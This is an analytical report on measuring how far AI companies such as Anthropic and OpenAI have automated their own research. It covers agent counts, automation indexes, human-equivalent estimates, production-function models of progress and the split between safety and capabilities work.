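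A company's headcount can fall for reasons other than automation, such as a shortage of funding or a change of strategy. It can also stay high, or rise, until automation is almost complete. As long as agents depend on people for some tasks, such as choosing research directions, better agents can make each of those people more valuable. A growing staff is therefore weak evidence that a company has automated little. Total headcount also doesn't show changes in seniority. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its agents' hours grew relative to its employees'.

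A breakdown of a company's compute shows how much goes to training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customers. Growth in internal inference suggests more automation, especially if it grows faster than inference for customers, because a company that was only getting bigger would probably need more of both. But a more efficient model can do the same research with less compute, and strong customer demand can lead a company to move chips away from internal use. Companies may also define these categories differently.

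The capital share takes its name from economics, where compute counts as capital and researchers as labour:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ all R&D spending × 100

It should rise as agents replace people, but it also rises when a company pays more for chips, wastes them or trains bigger models. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading it together with the distribution of compute. The invented company, which spends $1 billion of its R&D compute budget on agents, shows why:

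| | Researchers | R&D compute | Capital share | Agents' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | $10 billion | 91% | 10% |
| After replacing 500 people with agents | 500 | $10.5 billion | 95.5% | 14% |
| After buying larger training runs instead | 1,000 | $21 billion | 95.5% | 5% |

The capital share is the same in the last two rows, even though the company has automated a lot in one and nothing in the other.

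All three metrics describe automation that has already happened, so they give little warning. Research progress may also be far from proportional to them. Agents could do nearly all of a company's research while one task that only people could do still limited its pace. Automating that task might speed up research enormously but barely change the metrics.

### Anthropic's agents and automation index

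Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform. It also published an automation index showing that Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human intervention. At AL4, where Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家 reports that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August, but that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

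To build the index, Anthropic sampled weeks of staff work from July 2026. It used work records, Slack messages and other documents to list about 15,000 tasks, which it sorted into a tree of 542 nodes. The 378 nodes at the finest level cover an average of about 40 tasks each. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

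The judge's mistakes could shift the result noticeably. If it misclassified 10% of the tasks on each side of the line, a true share of 20% would appear as 26%. The February figure suggests that such mistakes were rare then, since a judge that wrongly placed 10% of tasks above the line could not have reported less than 1%, but far fewer tasks were near the line at the time. Agreement between raters is only a partial check, because two Claude models can make the same mistakes, and a person who relies on Claude's account of a task can repeat its errors.

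The cutoff between levels also makes the growth look more sudden than it probably was. A task is counted in full only once Claude leads it, so a modest improvement can push many tasks past the cutoff at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much research in August as in February.

A deeper problem is that AI changes which work a company does. Someone commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure for this reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and without Claude nobody would have done the work. Adding such jobs raises the share of work that AI leads even if people do as much of the core research as before.

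The sampling could also make the index too low. Anthropic started from records of what its staff did, and those records may include little of the work that one agent hands to another.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

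"Intern" here describes a level of ability, which OpenAI could reach with ten agents or ten thousand, so its interns can't be counted like employees. The company's usage figures better indicate the amount of labour, and the journalist 龙 reports many of them in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

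The figure measures how long agents run, although 龙 describes it as agents producing three times as much work as people. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full working day to the figure.

By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for the top tenth. At these prices, the heaviest users' agents cost more than the $1 million a year that the invented company pays for a researcher. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since list prices normally include a profit.

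OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type. Between January and August, writing code for research and infrastructure increased the most, by about 198,000 output tokens a day per researcher. It was followed by technical help and review, which increased by 159,000, and starting, monitoring and debugging experiments, which increased by 133,000. Agents produced very few tokens on deciding what to study or whether to stop a project. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

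Token counts are a poor measure of how much such decisions matter, because cancelling a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code. Even so, the breakdown fits the definition of an intern better than that of a researcher.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions against crediting agents with the whole increase, because the company's compute also grew a lot over the same period.

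### Why the units disagree

The two companies' reports contain at least five units of agent labour, and each can rise without any more research getting done:

| Unit | Example | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | About 30,000 at Anthropic | Splitting one job among several agents |
| Agent-hours | 3.1 per hour of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Slow models, or agents waiting for a reply |
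| Output tokens | A 124-fold increase for the median employee in OpenAI's research organisation since December 2025 | Longer answers to the same questions |
| Dollars of inference | More than $600 a day for OpenAI's median researcher | Higher prices or a more expensive model |
| Human-equivalent hours | Four years of work on software fixes at Anthropic | A generous guess at how long people would take |

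Some measures of effort can fall even when research speeds up. If a new model finishes in one hour what used to take four, the agent-hours for that job drop by three-quarters. A cheaper model similarly reduces the dollars spent.

Two figures for Anthropic show how much measurements in different units can differ. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. But 30,000 agents running day and night would work about 5 million hours a week. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February, who would together work 80,000 hours in a 40-hour week, so the ratio would be 63 to 1. If the staff had doubled by August, the ratio would still be more than 31 to 1.

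The word "interactive" probably explains much of the gap. It covers agents that talk with an employee, but may not cover agents that run on a schedule or that another agent started. The 30,000 may also have been counted at a busy moment rather than averaged over time.

Many agents may be idle as well. Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents had run all month, that would be about 45 decisions an hour each, or fewer than one a minute. The monitor may not cover every decision, and agents must sometimes wait for an experiment to finish. But *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. A count of running agents does not distinguish those waiting for an answer from those writing code.

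Money is easier to compare across companies, but only roughly. In an Anthropic safety experiment, agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At OpenAI, half of the researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use more than $7,000, so the average is at least $940 per researcher per day. At 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per day, that is at least $38 an hour. Some difference is to be expected because the OpenAI figure is based on customer prices.

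At $22.50 an hour, 30,000 agents running continuously would cost about $16 million a day, or $1.5 billion a quarter. That is about 15% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the estimate, though crude, is at least plausible.

### How many people 30,000 agents replace

A human-equivalent is one full-time person's worth of finished work. This formula converts agents into human-equivalents, leaving aside for now the people who supervise them:

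human-equivalents = agents × (hours each works per week ÷ 40) × speed × success rate

An agent's speed here means the number of hours a skilled person would need to do what the agent attempts in one hour. Two cases from Anthropic give very different speeds. In one, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude did in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, its speed was 8 to 12.

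The other case is the 800-hour safety experiment. Two people had spent about a week on the same problem, roughly 80 hours in total, and the agents got about four times as far. If the people had kept progressing at the same rate, they would have needed about 340 hours in total to match the agents, so the agents' speed was about 0.4 hours of human work per agent-hour. That assumption is doubtful, since the people might have got stuck. But the crash is probably no more typical, because Anthropic chose it as an example of what Claude can do.

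The success rate is uncertain too. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, compared with 26% six months earlier. A Claude judge decided what counted as success. The table uses 76% for the middle case and keeps the number of agents at 30,000 throughout:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours each agent works per week | 40 | 84 | 168 |
| Speed | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
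| Success rate | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| Human-equivalents without review | 6,000 | 96,000 | 907,000 |
| Human-equivalents if people check everything | 3,000 | 5,100 | 6,200 |

The last row adds human review, on the assumption that Anthropic has 2,000 employees who each spend half the week checking agents' work, equivalent to 1,000 full-time reviewers. Half a week is realistic because Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need that long to read everything their agents produce. If a reviewer can check work that would take a person eight hours in one hour, the reviewers can check the work of 8,000 people. Subtracting the work that fails and the reviewers' own time leaves between 3,000 and 6,200 human-equivalents.

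The estimates range from 3,000 to 907,000 human-equivalents, a factor of about 300. Most of that range depends on whether unchecked work counts. If all work is reviewed, the high case gives only twice as many human-equivalents as the low case, even though its agents attempt 84 times as much work. Extra agents then add nothing until the company hires more reviewers, makes checking faster or trusts the agents more.

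AI reviewers can relieve some of this pressure. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Monitoring for dangerous behaviour already depends mostly on AI. Automated systems at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a person.

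Even if every unchecked result were correct, 907,000 human-equivalents would not amount to 907,000 independent researchers. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas and make similar mistakes. They would also need chips for their experiments. Anthropic probably had somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, little more than one per human-equivalent, and customers were using many of those chips.

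The lowest estimate, 3,000, is still larger than the company's whole staff in February. It assumes that all of the agents' work would otherwise have been worth paying people to do, which wasn't true of the 800 software fixes. If it were true of only a third of the work, the agents' checked output would equal the work of about 1,300 people, and the company would have spent 1,000 people's time checking it.

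### Faster work and more parallel work

A hundred human-equivalents could be a hundred agents working at human speed or ten agents working ten times as fast. Researchers call the first kind of gain parallel and the second serial acceleration. Both provide the same number of human-equivalent hours, but serial acceleration is more useful when each step depends on the one before.

A project that would take one person ten weeks might include four weeks of work that must be done in order and six weeks of work that can be split up. Ten agents working at human speed would finish in 4.6 weeks, because nine of them would be idle during the ordered part. One agent working ten times as fast would finish in one week. But if the four ordered weeks are spent waiting for a model to train, the fast agent would also need 4.6 weeks.

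The companies' figures mix parallel work with serial acceleration. OpenAI's researchers increasingly run four or more agent sessions at once, which is parallel work. Claude's two-hour repair of the crashing jobs was serial acceleration. The figure of 30,000 agents at Anthropic is a count of parallel workers and does not measure speed.

Staff surveys of productivity may not distinguish between doing each project faster and doing more projects at once. Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams in March 2026 how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, although the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A person could give that answer after finishing one project in a quarter of the time or running four projects at the usual pace.

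Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress in this way would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that about fivefold would be enough if the gain means serial acceleration. A fourfold serial acceleration would then nearly double the pace of progress, which is one reason to doubt that the fourfold gain in the survey represents one.

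*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives an outside estimate of how much Anthropic's pace has increased. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the estimate as a doubling, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI assistance. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How agents divide between safety and capabilities

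Neither company has published the number of agents that work on safety. The nearest figure is the 12% of Anthropic's AI-driven R&D compute that went to safety in one week of July 2026. If agents were divided in the same proportion, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would work on safety. The true number could be higher, because safety experiments often need less compute, or lower, if safety teams rely on a few agents that each use a lot of compute.

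OpenAI's breakdown by type of task doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work, since both kinds of researchers write code and debug experiments. The company argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but managers would still have to assign agents to safety work.

Anthropic's experiment, a serious attempt to have agents carry out a safety project from start to finish, took 800 agent-hours. A company with 30,000 agents gets through that many in 96 seconds, so it could run hundreds of such projects a day. It might not have enough people to choose the problems and judge the results, which people still did in the experiment.

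To report agents by purpose, a company would need a record of every session. Dean and Larsen's proposed compute logs would already cover the experiments that agents launch, which matters because an agent that uses little compute can start a training run that uses a lot. The session record would need to include who or what started the session, the project it served, the model and tokens it used, and the time the agent spent working rather than waiting.

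Tracing each agent back to a project matters because agents start other agents. Suppose ten agents work on safety and 90 on capabilities. If each safety agent splits its task with nine helpers, there are 100 safety agents and still 90 on capabilities. Safety's share of agents rises from 10% to 53%, although the company has started no new safety project. Its share of tokens would change much less if the helpers only divided up the existing work. A company that wanted to look good could easily exploit this, so agents' compute is a more reliable measure of safety's share than their number.

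Chan and colleagues suggest that one AI classifier could label the jobs on a company's chips and another could label the logs of its agents. Mixed-purpose work would still be hard to classify. An agent that repairs a crashed cluster helps every team that uses the cluster, and monitoring other agents may not count as research. The company could list such agents separately or divide their compute among the projects they serve.

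Agent logs alone would not show how much time researchers spend directing agents and reviewing their work. Chan and colleagues propose software to track this time, and staff surveys to compare the productivity gains of safety teams with those of other teams. Safety results may take longer to check, because safety is harder to measure. If a safety researcher can review the work of four agents and a capabilities researcher can review the work of twelve, giving them twelve agents each leaves the work of eight of the safety researcher's agents unchecked.

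## Economic models that link inputs to progress

An AI company that adds agents gains little if nobody can review their work, and one that adds chips gains little if its researchers have no experiments worth running. Economists describe this dependence with a production function, a formula that gives the output of any mix of inputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this one for AI research:

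rate of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which let a company build a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Compute here means only the computation researchers use for experiments. The formula multiplies the inputs together, a form economists call a Cobb-Douglas function.

### What the exponents mean

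Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent. If labour grows by 1% and compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by about 0.55%. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37. Doubling both multiplies it by 2, because the exponents add up to one.

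The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses. He also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse, so doubling labour could multiply progress by between 1.23 and 1.62. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. In his formula, doubling labour means that everyone works twice as fast (serial acceleration), not that the staff doubles in size.

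AI progress comes from both better software and using more compute to train models. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If everyone at a company worked four times as fast, software progress would be about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. With his alternative exponents, overall progress would be 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

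A gain in one kind of work produces a smaller gain in overall progress. Engineering, for example, is only part of research labour, which is only one input to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's study of Anthropic, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up AI progress as a whole by only 15% to 20%.

### Diminishing returns and complements

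In Greenblatt's formula, each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before, because it has to share the same compute. Doubling a company's labour raises its rate of progress by 46%. Adding the same amount of labour again adds another 37% of the original rate, and doing so a third time adds 31%.

How quickly the gains shrink depends on whether labour can replace compute. Economists call inputs that need each other complements, and inputs that can replace each other substitutes. Kwa (2026) compares complements to left and right shoes, and substitutes to butter and margarine. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for the shoes, 1 for a Cobb-Douglas function and higher for butter and margarine.

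Labour and compute may be stronger complements than Greenblatt assumes. This table compares his formula with one that keeps his weights but lowers the elasticity of substitution to 0.5. Compute stays fixed throughout:

| Labour multiplied by | Progress in Greenblatt's formula | Progress with stronger complements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same progress when labour doubles, so data from a period of modest growth could hardly distinguish between them. Their predictions differ greatly for a hundredfold increase, which matters for a company that can start thousands of agents. If labour and chips are stronger complements, no amount of extra labour would raise the rate of progress above 2.2 times its original level unless the company also bought more chips.

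Kwa used the same mathematics to work out what the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic means for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. The result depends surprisingly little on whether code and other work are complements:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Research output per person |
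|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

If coding and other research work are strong complements, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding and moved most of their time to the other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding but have gained less speed at it. Either way, their research output has almost tripled. Kwa rules out the most extreme complementarity because researchers at Anthropic surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code.

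Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5 times, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people ask it for programs they barely need. If the new code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, his estimate falls to about two times. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The calculation covers only the tasks within a researcher's day, so it doesn't show whether labour and compute are complements.

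### Parallel workers and harder ideas

Many workers on one problem duplicate each other's efforts and have to wait for each other's results. A simple model of this raises the number of workers to a power below one. If the power is 0.6, ten times as many agents provide only about four times as much effective labour. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress then rises to 2.1 times its former rate, compared with 3.5 times if the original workers became ten times as fast.

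Research can also get harder as it advances, because people make the easy discoveries first. Economists have measured this decline in research productivity in several industries. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. A company whose effort doubles every year then doubles its software efficiency once a year. If agents suddenly double the company's effort, progress is twice as fast at first, but the company soon reaches harder problems and its pace falls back towards one doubling a year. To stay at the higher speed, it needs the contribution from AI to keep growing.

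*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about what happens when better software produces better AI researchers. Some expect each improvement to speed up the next, until years of progress happen in one year. Others expect harder problems or a shortage of compute to stop this feedback.

Agents complicate the formula because they supply labour but run on compute. If they could do all of a company's research labour, and many agents were as good as a few fast ones, doubling the company's chips would double both inputs. Progress would then double, compared with a 37% rise when people supply the labour. Applying the power of 0.6 for parallel work would reduce the gain to 72%. In both cases, compute becomes a better guide to progress as automation advances.

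### How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI

These formulas were central to a dispute in November 2026. METR had studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal results, staffing data and training compute figures, and had interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

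METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is also tentative, and METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

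*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour would have to increase to produce such a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Because software is only part of progress, she reasoned that it would have to advance two to three times as fast. She gave labour and experiment compute equal exponents of 0.5, so labour would have to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raised her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

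Her calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, a company has good reason to buy twice as much compute to test them. Training compute is separate, so METR could be right to rule out growth in training compute even if compute for experiments had grown a great deal.

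In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, and dividing the gain in proportion to their exponents attributes 55% of it to labour. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%. If that 80% is the joint effect of AI and extra compute, AI accounts for 55% of it, or 44% of the whole acceleration, while compute accounts for 36% of the whole and the remaining 20% is unexplained.

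### The cost of extra compute

According to Barlark, Tadepalli's result assumes that each extra chip costs as much as the last, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. If scarcity makes each extra chip more expensive, it makes sense to buy less than twice as much compute when AI doubles labour, and more of the progress should then be credited to AI.

The table applies Greenblatt's formula to a company that keeps adding compute until the next chip would cost more than the progress it brings. The last column assumes, like Tadepalli, that METR's 80% covers labour and compute together:

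| Rise in the cost of an extra chip with each doubling of compute | Compute added when AI doubles labour | AI's part of the joint effect | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 66% | 63% | 50% |
| 30% | 51% | 67% | 54% |
| 150% | 23% | 81% | 64% |

The last row matches a figure that Barlark attributes to Tadepalli, who found that AI gets 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5 times with every doubling, which would be very steep. But the table also shows that the claim of less than 50% is fragile, because a rise of only 15% brings AI's share back to half.

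If labour and compute were stronger complements, extra labour would be less useful without extra compute, which would support Tadepalli's argument. One Anthropic researcher in Barlark's summary describes being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". A lower exponent for labour would also support the argument. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a company that allocates its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, so MiniMax's spending on staff and R&D compute implies an exponent of about 0.25 for labour. That is probably too low for a company like Anthropic today, because some of its R&D compute runs agents and so counts as labour.

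The weakest part of the argument is that Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. Research compute was already growing before the acceleration, so for the argument to hold, it would have to have grown faster than before. You's figure of fourfold yearly growth covers all of Anthropic's compute spending, so it doesn't show whether experiments took a larger share in the past year.

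METR saw much more of the relevant data, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for its 80% estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind METR's conclusion that there was no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR treated extra experiments as a separate cause or as part of AI's effect.

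The two positions may be compatible. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made them worthwhile, AI caused the whole gain, including the part that came through compute. Barlark reports that Tadepalli suggests something similar as a charitable reading of METR. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for deciding whether to limit R&D compute. If AI doubled labour and a limit held compute constant, progress would be 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

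The dispute also affects how powerful Anthropic's agents appear. In Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires labour to rise more than fivefold if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times if compute rises with labour. An observer who overlooked the extra compute would conclude that AI had sped up researchers about twice as much as it had.

### The effect of a six-week training delay

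Limiting one input does little if a company can continue its research with the others. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed a new model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. The group's median estimate was that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

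The effect is small because R&D continued during the delay. Researchers and agents could keep looking for better methods with their existing models, and the later training run could use whatever they found. The estimate covers only the effect of the postponement, so it leaves out the value of any safety work Anthropic finished in those six weeks.

Lifland expects a larger effect from a rule that makes a company wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait affects research labour directly and recurs with each model, whereas Anthropic delayed a single training run.

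Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model. They found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day period would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

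All these results depend on how the model relates labour, compute and software progress, and the data for estimating that relationship are poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress almost tenfold. Much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better data, and a few innovations that work best at large scale may account for much of the rest. If so, small experiments would reveal less about the methods that matter, and delaying a large training run could harm a company more than the model predicts.

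### Separate functions for safety and capabilities

A production function might seem to offer a way to turn a safety share into a comparison of speeds. That requires one function for each kind of research:

safety rate = A × safety labour^a × safety compute^(1 − a)

capabilities rate = B × capabilities labour^b × capabilities compute^(1 − b)

The constants A and B represent productivity, or how much progress a given mix of inputs brings. In the invented company, safety has 150 researchers to capabilities' 850, and $600 million of compute to $9.4 billion. Suppose that both kinds of research are equally productive and that labour has an exponent of 0.55 in both. The ratio of the two rates is then

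(150 ÷ 850)^0.55 × (0.6 ÷ 9.4)^0.45 = 0.385 × 0.290 = 0.11

Safety research advances at about a ninth of the speed of capabilities research. This result doesn't depend much on the labour exponent, as long as it is the same for both fields. An exponent of 0.3 gives a speed ratio of 0.09, and 0.7 gives 0.13. The speed ratio always lies between the ratio for compute, 0.06, and the ratio for people, 0.18.

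The calculation breaks down when the exponents differ. Suppose that safety research depends more on people, so that its exponents are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, while capabilities research keeps 0.55 and 0.45. If one leaves A and B equal, the answer depends on the unit in which one measures compute:

| Unit for compute | Safety rate ÷ capabilities rate |
|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.01 |
| Millions of dollars | 0.09 |
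| Billions of dollars | 0.26 |

Writing $600 million as $0.6 billion does not change the speed of research. With the true constants, a change of unit would alter A and B but leave the ratio the same. Nobody has measured those constants, so the ratio could be any of these figures or something quite different. The figure of 0.11 looked more solid than it was because the units cancelled out when the exponents were equal, but it still depended on the assumption that A equals B.

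Nobody can measure A without an agreed unit of safety progress, and estimates of software progress are too uncertain to determine B precisely. Safety's share of inputs therefore does not determine the ratio between the speeds of safety and capabilities progress. Two companies with the same safety share could have very different ratios if one had found a more productive approach to safety.

The model is more useful for estimating the effect of a change within one company, because the constants cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the invented company doubles its safety compute to $1.2 billion. If the extra compute comes from capabilities research, one of the sources in Gan's model, capabilities research slows by about 3%. Safety research speeds up by 37% if its exponent for compute is 0.45, or by 23% if it is 0.3. The ratio of speeds therefore rises by 27% to 41%, whatever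 its original value.

The same company could instead move 150 researchers from capabilities to safety. With equal exponents, safety research would speed up by 46% and capabilities research would slow by 10%. This assumes the people who moved would be as good at safety research as those already doing it, which is doubtful in the first few months.

### Whether safety research is harder to run in parallel

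Two companies with the same exponents for labour could still gain different amounts from agents. Safety research may be harder than capabilities research to divide among many workers, so it could gain less. Capabilities researchers can often try a hundred changes to a training method at once and keep the one with the best score. Safety researchers may first have to work out what to measure, and each result can change the next question. But some safety work is easy to divide, such as searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

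Suppose that a company gives both capabilities and safety research ten times as much agent labour and the same experiment compute as before. Raising the number of agents to the power of 0.6 for capabilities and 0.4 for safety accounts for duplicated work. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 in both, capabilities research becomes 2.1 times as fast and safety research 1.7 times as fast, so safety falls further behind even though its share of agents has not changed.

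A possible reply is that safety research needs less compute, as Anthropic has cautioned, so a shortage of chips slows it less. The formula represents this with a higher exponent for labour. If that exponent is 0.85 for safety, tenfold agent labour makes safety research 2.2 times as fast, a slightly larger speedup than for capabilities research. The speedup depends on the product of the two exponents, which here is 0.33 for capabilities and 0.34 for safety. All these values are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result.

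The reply also weakens the case for giving safety more compute. With an exponent of 0.15 for compute, doubling the safety team's chips would speed up its research by only 11%, while doubling its effective labour would speed it up by 80%. But if effective labour grows with the number of parallel agents raised to the power of 0.4, doubling it would take more than five times as many agents.

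## Evidence on whether inputs predict results

The exponents in these formulas are mostly guesses, but there is evidence on how adding inputs affects research results. Economists have decades of data from older industries. More recently, researchers have measured how much programmers gain from AI and what AI agents achieve in research on a fixed budget. Results usually grew much less than inputs, and equal inputs often led to very different results.

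### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It defines research productivity as growth per effective researcher.

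The study's best-known example is computer chips. For decades the industry doubled the density of components on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's Law. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the study, reports that research productivity, or progress per researcher, fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it every ten years.

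The number of researchers was a poor guide to the speed of progress in chips. A forecast based on staff alone would have had chips improving 18 times as fast as in the 1970s, which did not happen. The extra researchers still mattered, because the formula implies that if the industry had gone back to its 1970s staff, a doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two.

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every area they studied, and the blog Nintil cites a follow-up that found a similar result using their method outside the United States. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating steady doubling as the normal result of steady effort. Chip density had already doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. The next doubling would add as much density as all the previous ones combined, so unsurprisingly it needs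 more people. Measured by the density each one adds, today's researchers are almost two million times as productive as those of the 1970s.

Both calculations use the same count of researchers and differ only in the unit of output. Safety research has no agreed unit, so nobody can say whether its productivity is rising or falling. If its productivity fell as fast as the chip industry's, the field would have to grow by about 7% a year to keep progressing at the same rate. McAleese's estimates of growth in technical safety staff are all well above that. However, productivity in a young field might rise for years as researchers build shared tools, or fall faster than in the chip industry once they have found the easy results.

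### A few people produce much of the output

A headcount counts every researcher equally, but their output varies greatly. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka noticed that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 scientists with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that the 6% of scientists with ten or more papers write about 45% of the total. Important results may be even more concentrated, since most papers have little influence.

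If output in the invented company follows the same pattern, nine of its 150 safety researchers produce 45% of the safety team's results. If a competitor hired those nine, headcount would fall by 6% and output by 45%. Nine typical replacements would restore the headcount but less than a tenth of the lost output.

This is a bigger problem for small counts than for large ones. In a field of a thousand people, the most productive researchers probably make up a similar proportion from one year to the next, so growth in the total is still some evidence of growth in output. But a company with 40 safety researchers could easily produce less safety research than one with 30. Safety and capabilities headcounts are also hard to compare, because they don't show which field attracts the strongest people.

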